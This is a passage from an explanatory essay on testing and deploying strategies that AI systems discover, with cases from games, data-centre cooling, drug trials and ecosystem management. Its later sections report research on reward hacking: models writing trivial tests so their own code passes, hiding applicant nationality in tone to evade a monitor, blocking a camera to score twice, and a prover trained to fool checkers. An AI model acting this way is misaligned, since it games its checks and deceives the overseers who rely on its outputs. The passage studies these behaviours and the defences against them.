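- Swapping the two sides' positions should make no difference to the player whose turn it is. It did in 0.01% of 400,000.

The program was consistent nearly all the time, but some exceptions were serious. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven.

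The researchers also asked the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
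| Forecasts of a quantity that can only rise, or only fall, do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance of A and B together is the same whether calculated from A or from B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues take the last row as a sign that more complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the score in that row is a square root, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong, while the first two rows require more than 20. This lower threshold probably accounts for some of the high rate. The models are also from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

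Passing a check proves very little, even though failing one proves there is an error. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks in the first, second and fourth rows perfectly, and a chess program that rates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks. Improving on one check may not help with the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations in the first row fell to 2.9%, but the results for rewording and combined chances did not improve.

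Sudden changes in KataGo's estimated chance of winning are inconsistencies too. A correct estimate already accounts for the opponent's best reply. If KataGo plays the move it rates highest and its estimate then drops from 99% to almost nothing after one reply, at least one of those estimates was badly wrong. A tester could have detected the weakness automatically by checking for such drops, but only in games where somebody had already built a ring.

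### Searching for rare failures

If a policy fails with probability p in each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 random tests will miss it 90% of the time, and 100,000 tests will miss it 37% of the time. A tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real trials are usually far shorter, so a trial without failures usually can't rule out a failure this rare.

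*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it typically fell about once in 110,000 runs. Testers would have needed more than 300,000 random test runs to be fairly sure of seeing one fall.

Their solution was to learn from the humanoid's earlier, clumsier versions, which had fallen much more often:

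1. Use the training records to train a second network that predicts, from the starting posture, how likely a fall is.
2. Draw many starting postures at random and pick the one with the highest predicted risk.
3. Run the finished policy from that posture.
4. Repeat with new postures until it falls.

The method usually found a fall within a few dozen runs. In a driving simulator, it needed about 5 runs to find a crash, while random testing needed about 1,000.

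Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is, because the search targets dangerous cases. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, the method used to reweight hospital records. If the search tests a posture 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each fall from it counts as a thousandth of a fall. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing between those, while directed testing identified a version at least three times as reliable.

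The method assumes that the finished policy fails in much the same way as its earlier versions, which is risky for an unusual strategy. If early versions of a fishing policy took some fish every year, their failures would reveal little about the dangers of closing a lake for several years and then fishing it heavily. The search also covers only conditions that somebody thought to include, as domain randomisation does, so it might never reveal that the humanoid falls on ice.

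Other methods can find failures without records of earlier ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which a game-playing policy goes wrong. Variety is useful because a search for only the worst failure may keep returning to the same one.

### When there is no opponent

In Go, an opponent who knows a strategy's weak point can aim for it in every game. A forest management plan has no such opponent. If a particular sequence of droughts would make the plan fail but occurs once in 100,000 years, it will stay that rare whatever the manager does. Without an opponent, how often a failure will happen matters more than whether it exists, so estimating its probability is as important as finding it.

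*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of a neural-network decoder, a program that works out from measurements which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A second program, trained to fool the decoder, succeeded 91.2% of the time. Retraining the decoder cut this to 16.2%, but a new attacking program then found another weak point, much as happened with KataGo. Retraining also lowered the decoder's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. Random noise hits a weak point only by chance, so in everyday use the lost accuracy could matter more than the repair.

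Some things do behave like opponents. An optimiser can seek out errors in a simulator as persistently as the attacker sought out rings. People also adapt to rules. If a quota counts only the fish a crew brings ashore, the crew may keep the large ones and throw the rest back dead.

In ecosystem management and medicine, the nearest analogue is probably the evolution of resistance in pests and pathogens. Suppose a field has a million insects, one of which carries a gene that makes it immune to a new spray, and yearly spraying kills 99% of the rest. The population grows back to a million every spring, and the young inherit their parents' immunity. The number of immune insects rises about a hundredfold in each of the first two years, from 1 to 100 to roughly 10,000. The spraying plan would look excellent in a two-year trial because it kills 99% of the insects in both years, but it kills 98% in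 the third year, about 50% in the fourth and only 1% in the fifth.

Like the Go attackers, the insects in this example face a policy that never changes, and each round favours whatever gets past it. The comparison is limited, because evolution does not plan ahead or use a copy of the policy, and it can only build on variations that arise in the population. Resistance may also have drawbacks for the insects that slow its spread.

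Managers can look for this kind of failure before the average gets worse. In the example, the kill rate is still 99% after the second spraying, but about 1% of the surviving insects are immune. If the manager collects 300 survivors and sprays them again, there is a 95% chance that at least one is immune.

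## How should a new strategy be introduced into the real world?

People will learn some things about a strategy only by using it, however well it has done on past records, in simulators and against attackers. In a *staged deployment*, they expand its use step by step, with conditions set in advance for continuing, stopping or going back. This lets them learn while mistakes are still small.

### From watching to acting

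The usual first step is to run the system alongside current practice without acting on its output, which engineers call *shadow mode*. A planned study of the AI Clinician in four British intensive care units is an example. Shadow mode shows whether the software handles late or missing data, how often it disagrees with the staff, and whether it would ever break a fixed limit. It also tests the system's predictions whenever the staff happen to choose the same action. It can't show what would have happened if the staff had followed the system in the other cases, which matter most for a strategy that no human would have conceived.

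Next, the system gives advice that people approve or refuse. Staff can see what happens when they follow an unusual recommendation, and their reasons for refusing others may reveal a limit that nobody had written down. But refusals also distort the system's record. Suppose it makes 80 ordinary recommendations and 20 strange ones, and staff accept 76 of the ordinary ones and 4 of the strange ones. If all 80 accepted recommendations turn out well, the system has a perfect record, but only 4 of them tested anything new. Later, a long run of good advice can lead people to approve everything without checking it.

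In a small trial, the system acts on its own for a limited time or in a limited place. This is the first test of the whole policy, including actions that people would have refused and sequences in which one odd action prepares for the next. The trial should be reversible, which means that any harm can be repaired after the system is switched off. An hour of poor cooling in a building meets this condition, but a decade of poor fishing decisions may not, because the lake may not recover.

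Wider use then brings rare conditions, slow side effects and people who change their behaviour in response to the strategy. At this stage the system needs limits on what it may do, continuous monitoring and a *fallback*, meaning an older method that can take over at short notice.

### What a clean record rules out

A strategy that completes n independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It holds because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np) when the failure rate p is small, and this falls to 5% when np is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, people can rule out only failure rates above 1%. They would need 30,000 such trials to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

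The trials also have to be independent. A controller that issues a command every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month. If those decisions were independent, a month without failures would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,900. But if the controller fails only in heatwaves, a mild month contains no useful trials.

Ecosystems provide far fewer trials. Ten lakes watched for three years give 30 lake-years, which can rule out only failure rates above 10% a year. Even this is optimistic, because neighbouring lakes share the same weather. Three years is also too short to reveal a harm that takes eight years to appear.

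### Cooling Google's data centres

Google introduced AI control of its data-centre cooling in stages. DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records to predict how settings would affect energy use. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke operating limits. In 2016, engineers tested the system at a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. With the recommendations on, cooling used 40% less energy.

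The operators learned from the advice, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines could save energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Google therefore let the system control the cooling directly, with eight safeguards. The system discards any action it is not confident about. It checks the rest against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checks them again before acting. If the system breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also gave up some savings by confining the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and planned to widen the range later.

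Automatic control improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to additional training data. This evidence is weaker than an on-off test because the baseline was the centres' performance before AI control, and the weather or equipment may have changed since. The system also surprised operators by using winter conditions to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

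*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test of a similar system on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The new system alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the test, so it was a strong baseline. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that the effects of one controller weren't attributed to the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new system used 9% less energy than the old one on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

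A live trial was necessary because the old controller followed fixed rules, so its records covered few alternative actions. Networks trained on those records often predicted the same energy use whatever action was proposed. The trial also helped to show what the managers wanted, because they could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every limit in advance. The researchers ended up with 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and had to relax some that were so tight that both controllers broke them.

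The savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, so the average savings over a whole year could differ from those over these three months. The researchers also did not let the system control the order in which the cooling machines switch on. That order can change only every few weeks, so a test that alternates daily could not have evaluated it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two tests as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they were field experiments and not a broad, lasting rollout.

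### Rentosertib

Medicine has more formal stages. Researchers test mainly safety and dosage in a small number of people in Phase 1, look for signs of benefit in patients in Phase 2, and test the benefit in a larger group in Phase 3. The same stages apply whether a chemist or a computer proposed the drug.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks.

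| Group | Patients | Patients with at least one adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% |
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% |

The trial's main purpose was to compare these rates, which were similar. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. If none of the 18 patients in a group had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one patient in six, by the rule of three.

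The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but combining the two margins of error gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 ml, so the drug may have had no benefit. The 60 mg once-a-day schedule also had the best result of the three, so the optimiser's curse applies. The result justified running a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the drug works.

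The larger trial is under way. Under the plan Insilico Medicine (2026) published in July 2026, 320 patients will take either rentosertib once a day or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company announced separately that September that the first patient had received a dose. AI has not shortened this stage much. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its fastest programmes take 9 to 18 months to produce a drug candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

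### Adaptive management

An ecosystem manager rarely has 320 similar lakes to test a strategy on, or sees results within a year. Since the 1970s, ecologists have therefore developed *adaptive management*, in which managers use the results of each decision to learn how the ecosystem works and to inform the next one.

Suppose managers have two models of a duck population. In one, hunters mostly shoot ducks that would have died over the winter anyway. In the other, every duck shot is an extra death. If the hunting season is long, the first model predicts 9 million ducks next spring and the second predicts 8 million. The managers think the models are equally likely. They allow a long season, and a survey with a standard error of 0.5 million counts 8.2 million ducks the next spring. This count is about 3.3 times as likely under the second model, so the probability of that model rises from 50%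 to 77%.

If the season is short, however, both models might predict 9.2 million ducks, and the survey could not help managers choose between them. In *passive* adaptive management, managers choose whatever looks best under current beliefs and learn from the result if they can. In *active* adaptive management, they also count the value of learning, so they might allow a long season in a few regions because the models predict different results for it. Under passive management, nobody will try a new strategy unless it already looks best under the existing models.

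*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three passive American programmes. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules by a method like the one above, but climate change is making its models less reliable. A framework for the Delaware Bay, where red knots, a shorebird, declined after people harvested more horseshoe crabs, included only two models. On the Tallapoosa River, managers spent nearly a decade learning how a dam should release water, and people still disagree about the best flows. The formal analysis had reduced the river to three possible states and the dam's almost unlimited options to four.

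Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could handle more complicated problems because a program can practise in many simulated environments without committing to one model. Practice in the real environment would be far too slow. The cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested collected about 300 observations a day, and a fishery with one survey a year would need three centuries to match one day of that data. Most of a program's experience would therefore have to come from simulators, which brings back the original problem of simulator errors.

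In a 2017 study described in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Learning by doing*, Emilie Lindkvist and colleagues had a learning program harvest a simulated resource whose growth rate changed. The program did best when it tried modest variations on the action it estimated to be best. When growth rates fell or fluctuated, updating its estimates quickly also helped. Small variations are also safer in a real ecosystem, but they can miss a strategy that works only as a whole. For example, fishing slightly less for one year brings little of the benefit that the walleye policy gets from closing a lake for several years.

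### Comparing with places left alone

An ecosystem changes for many reasons, so a strategy may appear to cause a change that would have happened without it. A *before-after-control-impact* design deals with this by measuring two sites before and after one of them gets the new strategy.

Suppose a survey finds 100 fish in a lake before a new policy and 130 afterwards. In a similar lake under the old policy, the count rises from 90 to 110 over the same period. The policy's estimated effect is 30 − 20 = 10 fish, a third of what a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

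The calculation assumes that, without the new policy, the populations of the two lakes would have changed by the same number of fish. With only one lake in each group, a disease outbreak in either could produce the whole difference. A better design uses several lakes in each group, measures their fish populations for several years beforehand to see whether they usually rise and fall together, and randomly chooses which lakes get the new policy.

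### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Sometimes no comparison site exists, as with Macquarie Island, an Australian nature reserve about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, so in 1978 managers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the number of rabbits fell from over 350,000 in the late 1970s to fewer than 30,000 in the 1980s and early 1990s.

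Cats were also killing large numbers of seabirds, and managers set out to remove them. They killed the last cat in 2000. By 2005 there were about 221,000 rabbits, and the vegetation was badly damaged again.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that the virus programme had faltered at almost the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the laboratory made its last batch in October 2000. Twenty years of regrowth had also left plenty for rabbits to eat, and warmer autumns may have helped their young survive. Dowding and colleagues added that rabbits had established themselves on an island full of cats. Bergstrom and colleagues answered that those cats had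 plenty of seabirds to eat instead.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues then repeated their analysis with records of how many rabbits staff had infected each year. They concluded that removing the cats had added about 20,000 or 40,000 rabbits, depending on which population estimates they used. The coefficients in their model correspond to increases of about 46% and 77%. But the analysis covers only 16 years, and the cats disappeared only once. If anything else changed around 2000 and stayed changed, such as the food supply, the estimated effect of removing the cats could include the effect of that change.

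An increase of 46% or 77% is also far below the more than sevenfold rise that Terauds and colleagues estimated. The cats' removal probably contributed to that rise but is unlikely to explain all of it. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a 2020 study of the island's albatrosses, also attributes the rise to several causes.

The managers' 1996 plan for the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and budgeted for the virus to control them, but the managers did not know that production of the virus would end. A fallback that depends on a single supplier can fail just when people need it. Even so, removing the cats was not clearly a mistake. Grey petrels were breeding on the island by May 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years, and Bergstrom and colleagues agreed that the eradication had been much needed.

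A later project to remove the rabbits, rats and mice shows the value of starting small, though its managers did so by accident. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that helicopters had dropped poison bait on about 8% of the island in 2010 when bad weather stopped the first attempt. Seabirds had died from the poison, so the government ordered a review, which found that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing. Before baiting again in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits and left fewer poisoned carcasses for seabirds to scavenge. Searchers found 0.93 dead animals per hectare of baited land in 2010 and 0.11 in 2011, although they searched harder the second time. By 2014, all three species were gone.

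### Gene drives and other interventions that spread

A *gene drive* is a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all of its offspring instead of the usual half. It is designed to spread, whereas the poison stayed where the helicopters dropped it, apart from what animals carried away. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and other pests.

A trial of a gene drive can become large even if it starts with a small release. Suppose a drive passes to every offspring and does its carriers no harm. If people release enough carriers for the drive to make up 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene, its share will roughly double each generation at first and reach about 64% after ten generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

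The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, published in 2014 and revised in 2021, sets out four phases. The first is laboratory work, including tests in small cages. The second moves to large cages in more natural conditions or to an isolated site such as an island. The third is open releases that grow in stages, and the fourth is wider use with long-term monitoring. Developers need new evidence and approval to move from one phase to the next.

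Each phase tests different things. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and their colleagues reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 11 generations. In 2021, a similar test in larger cages succeeded within a year. These tests could show whether the drive spreads as predicted and whether mosquitoes quickly become resistant to it, but not what happens when mosquitoes meet predators, compete with other species or fly to the next village.

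Developers can learn some of this from a version that dies out on its own. In 2019, the research project Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes were sterile and carried no gene drive, so they could not spread the change or reduce malaria. But the release let researchers study how long the males survived and how far they flew, and it gave villagers and regulators experience with a low-risk case. Public consent can also change between stages, and Burkina Faso's government stopped the project in August 2025.

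Data centre operators can gather evidence about a new system as they expand its use, because they can always switch back. For a self-sustaining gene drive, most of the evidence has to come before the first open release, which may be irreversible. The same is true of insects or viruses released to control a pest.

### When a small trial misleads

The results of a small trial may not hold at full scale. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of fish are spread evenly over 50 bays and mix freely every year. A manager tests a rule that takes 60% of the fish in one bay. This removes only 1.2% of the stock, and fish from the other bays soon replace those caught. The trial could continue for years with no sign of trouble. But if the manager applies the rule in all 50 bays, there are no other bays to supply replacements. If the stock can grow by at most 40% a year, it falls to at most 56% of its previous size each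 year, and less than 6% is left after five years.

A before-after-control-impact design would not reveal this problem, because the fish that make the trial look successful come from the untreated bays. The trial area has to be large enough to contain the animals' movements. For animals that cross an ocean, it may have to be the whole fishery.

*Tipping points* cause a different problem. Suppose plants cover 60% of a shallow lake's bed, and the water stays clear as long as they cover at least 30%. Clearing plants from a tenth of the bed for boats leaves 50% covered and does no visible harm, so a manager might expect clearing another quarter to be safe. But that would leave only 25% covered, so the water would turn murky, and the plants might not grow back because too little light would reach them.

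Expanding in small steps helps only if managers get a warning before the threshold and wait long enough to notice it. If the lake takes five years to respond and the manager clears more plants every year, the manager will take four more steps after the harmful one before its effect appears. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, so managers can watch for longer recovery times. Chapman and colleagues point out that such signals may indicate that a threshold is near without showing what to do about it.

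Sometimes the best small trial uses a whole smaller system rather than part of a larger one. Baiting 8% of Macquarie Island could reveal side effects, but not whether baiting would eliminate the rats, because rats from the other 92% would have moved back in. Islands already cleared of rats provided better evidence. But Springer reports that when planning began, the largest island cleared of black rats covered about 1,000 hectares, compared with Macquarie's 12,785, so the managers were still taking a considerable risk.

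### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have invested years in a strategy can usually find a reason to give it more time. A *stopping rule* reduces this temptation by setting in advance what people will measure, what result will end the trial, who will decide, and what will happen next.

A recent drug trial shows such a process. In early 2025, Pliant Therapeutics was testing bexotegrast for the same lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*, an independent safety committee recommended a pause after a review planned in advance. Pliant stopped giving the drug and enrolling patients, then ended the trial after a second group of outside experts examined the data. About 10% of patients taking the drug had adverse events related to their disease, compared with less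 than 3% on the placebo. Yet the drug showed early signs of improving forced vital capacity, the measure that had looked promising for rentosertib. If the review had covered only that measure, patients would probably have kept taking the drug.

Choosing the threshold means trading off false alarms against missed harm. Suppose 5% of lakes suffer a serious decline under the old policy, and managers try a new policy in 40 independent lakes.

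| Stop the trial if | Chance of stopping when the new policy is no worse (5%) | When it doubles the risk (10%) | When it quadruples the risk (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more lakes decline | 5% | 37% | 92% |
| 3 or more lakes decline | 32% | 78% | 99% |

A scientist might prefer the first rule because it causes few false alarms, but it would usually miss a doubling of the risk. If a declining lake can recover and the new policy promises a large benefit, missing a doubling may be acceptable. If the decline is permanent, the second rule is probably better, even though it would often stop a policy that is no worse than the old one.

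Checking repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers check five times as the data accumulate, and each check alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. They can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each check. They may still want to stop for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to expand the trial, especially if pausing has few drawbacks.

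Some warnings should prompt action even if nothing has gone wrong yet. ICCAT's "exceptional circumstances" clause, for example, applies when the tuna stock moves outside the range the models covered. A stopping rule must also allow for losses that are expected under the strategy. If a policy closes a lake for several years so that young fish can grow, a rule that ends the trial when catches fall would end it in the first year. The manager could instead check each year whether the young fish are surviving and gaining weight as fast as the simulator predicted, and reopen the lake under the old policy if they fall too far behind.

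## Should AI systems be limited to strategies that people can evaluate?

Staged deployment, like the methods described above, tests strategies that a system has already found. Developers can also restrict the search so that a system learns only strategies that people can judge. The same freedom that led AlphaGo to move 37 can also lead a system to plans with flaws that nobody can see.

Outside games like Go, the reward may leave out something that people want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that a high-scoring strategy nobody understands may then be a good one that people overlooked, or it may lead to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what they want. People can't always tell which, so the researchers designed a training method that gives a system no reason to learn either kind.

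### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering the person who gives the score. Others need several steps that work only together, as when a program that writes tests for its own code writes very easy ones, then passes them with bad code.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets hacks that take several steps. It changes what a system tries to maximise when it chooses an action:

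- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the immediate reward + all the rewards that follow later
- MONA: the immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

The overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, must forecast how good an action will be without seeing what it leads to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the points the program earns by passing easy tests also reinforce its earlier decision to write those tests. Under MONA they don't, so the program is rewarded for writing easy tests only if the overseer thinks they are good tests, and the overseer doesn't have to notice that the program could write easy tests to earn points later.

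The pond wardens from the first section show how much a system can still discover. They clear the weed only when it is dense, and score 10 and −3 in alternate years. After one year of this routine, a warden who started with a sparse pond is 13 points ahead of one who started with a dense pond. After two years they are level, and the lead keeps alternating between 13 and 0, so a sparse pond is worth about 6.5 points more on average. An overseer who knows this can add 6.5 points to any action that will leave the pond sparse next spring. Clearing a sparse pond then scores 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, and leaving it scores 10. Clearing a dense pond scores −3 + 6.5 = 3.5, and leaving it scores 2. Clearing scores higher in both cases, so the program learns to clear every spring, a better policy that none of the wardens follow.

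Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval accurately forecasts the results an expert would go on to achieve, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who wrongly sees no point in clearing a clean pond would give no approval for it, and the program would leave the pond alone.

### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With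 MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without information about nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

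The researchers think the first model was probably already inclined to avoid mentioning nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information.

In the third task, a program is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the program can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released results. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the program cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

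That version of MONA used perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from models trained to predict good and bad behaviour, as a real overseer might have to. The program never cheated, but at best it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe, because a program that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

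### Where the method stops

Approval has to come from a forecast, which rules out some obvious ways of producing approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model finish each case and based approval on the result. The cheating returned because the system learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision. A fisheries agency using MONA would face a similar problem if it approved each year's quota by simulating the rest of the plan, because any strategy that exploited an error in the simulator would win approval. The agency could ask researchers for a forecast instead, but they might correctly predict a high reward without noticing that it would come from a hack.

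MONA also can't prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The size of a step therefore matters. If a program submits a ten-year fishing plan for approval all at once, the whole plan is a single step, and the overseer has to find any flaw in it unaided.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make a move like move 37 "difficult, if not impossible" to learn. A professional asked to forecast that move's value would probably have rated it poorly. The researchers intended MONA for much more capable systems than those of 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time because they thought people could usually detect and fix those systems' hacks.

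### Staying close to what people do

A *quantilizer* limits a system in a different way. It starts with a *base distribution*, the probability that a person would choose each action. It ranks the actions by how well they meet the objective and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by those probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of human-like actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

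The attraction is a guarantee about harm that the objective leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the hidden harm, which is zero or more. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

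Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 fishing plans. One of them would ruin the fishery, a harm of 1 million points, and the rest do no hidden harm. The person's expected harm is 100 points. If the ruinous plan has the largest predicted catch, a program that maximises the predicted catch will choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the 100 plans with the largest predicted catches, so it picks the ruinous one 1% of the time. Its expected harm is 10,000 points, 100 times the person's.

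The same limit applies to good moves. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 based on that estimate would play it at most 1% of the time, no matter how good it was. It would never choose a strategy that no human would ever choose.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the starting behaviour is. If people would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000. If managers already overfish 5% of the time, multiplying by 100 gives a limit of 500%, which guarantees nothing.

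Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a system makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This is dangerous when the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harms are independent.

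Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition on the guarantee, which accounts for hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Suppose half of people's usual actions have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100. People break even on average, but a quantilizer that happened to choose only from the harmful half would lose 100 points each time.

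Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed objectives, using recordings of people playing. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward. A program that maximised these points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers and direct copying of people both beat the maximiser in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than copying in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two. The experiments support staying close to human behaviour, but they are weak evidence that quantilizers improve on imitation.

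### Training systems to give arguments people can check

These limits would rule out fewer useful strategies if people could evaluate more of them. One way to help people do this is to train systems to explain their answers in a form that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that it would accept. They repeated this process over several rounds.

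The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training produced both clearer explanations and more effective deception. The training also required problems with known answers, because each prover's training depends on which solutions are correct, and nobody has such answers for a new plan to manage a forest.

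### Debate before a weaker judge

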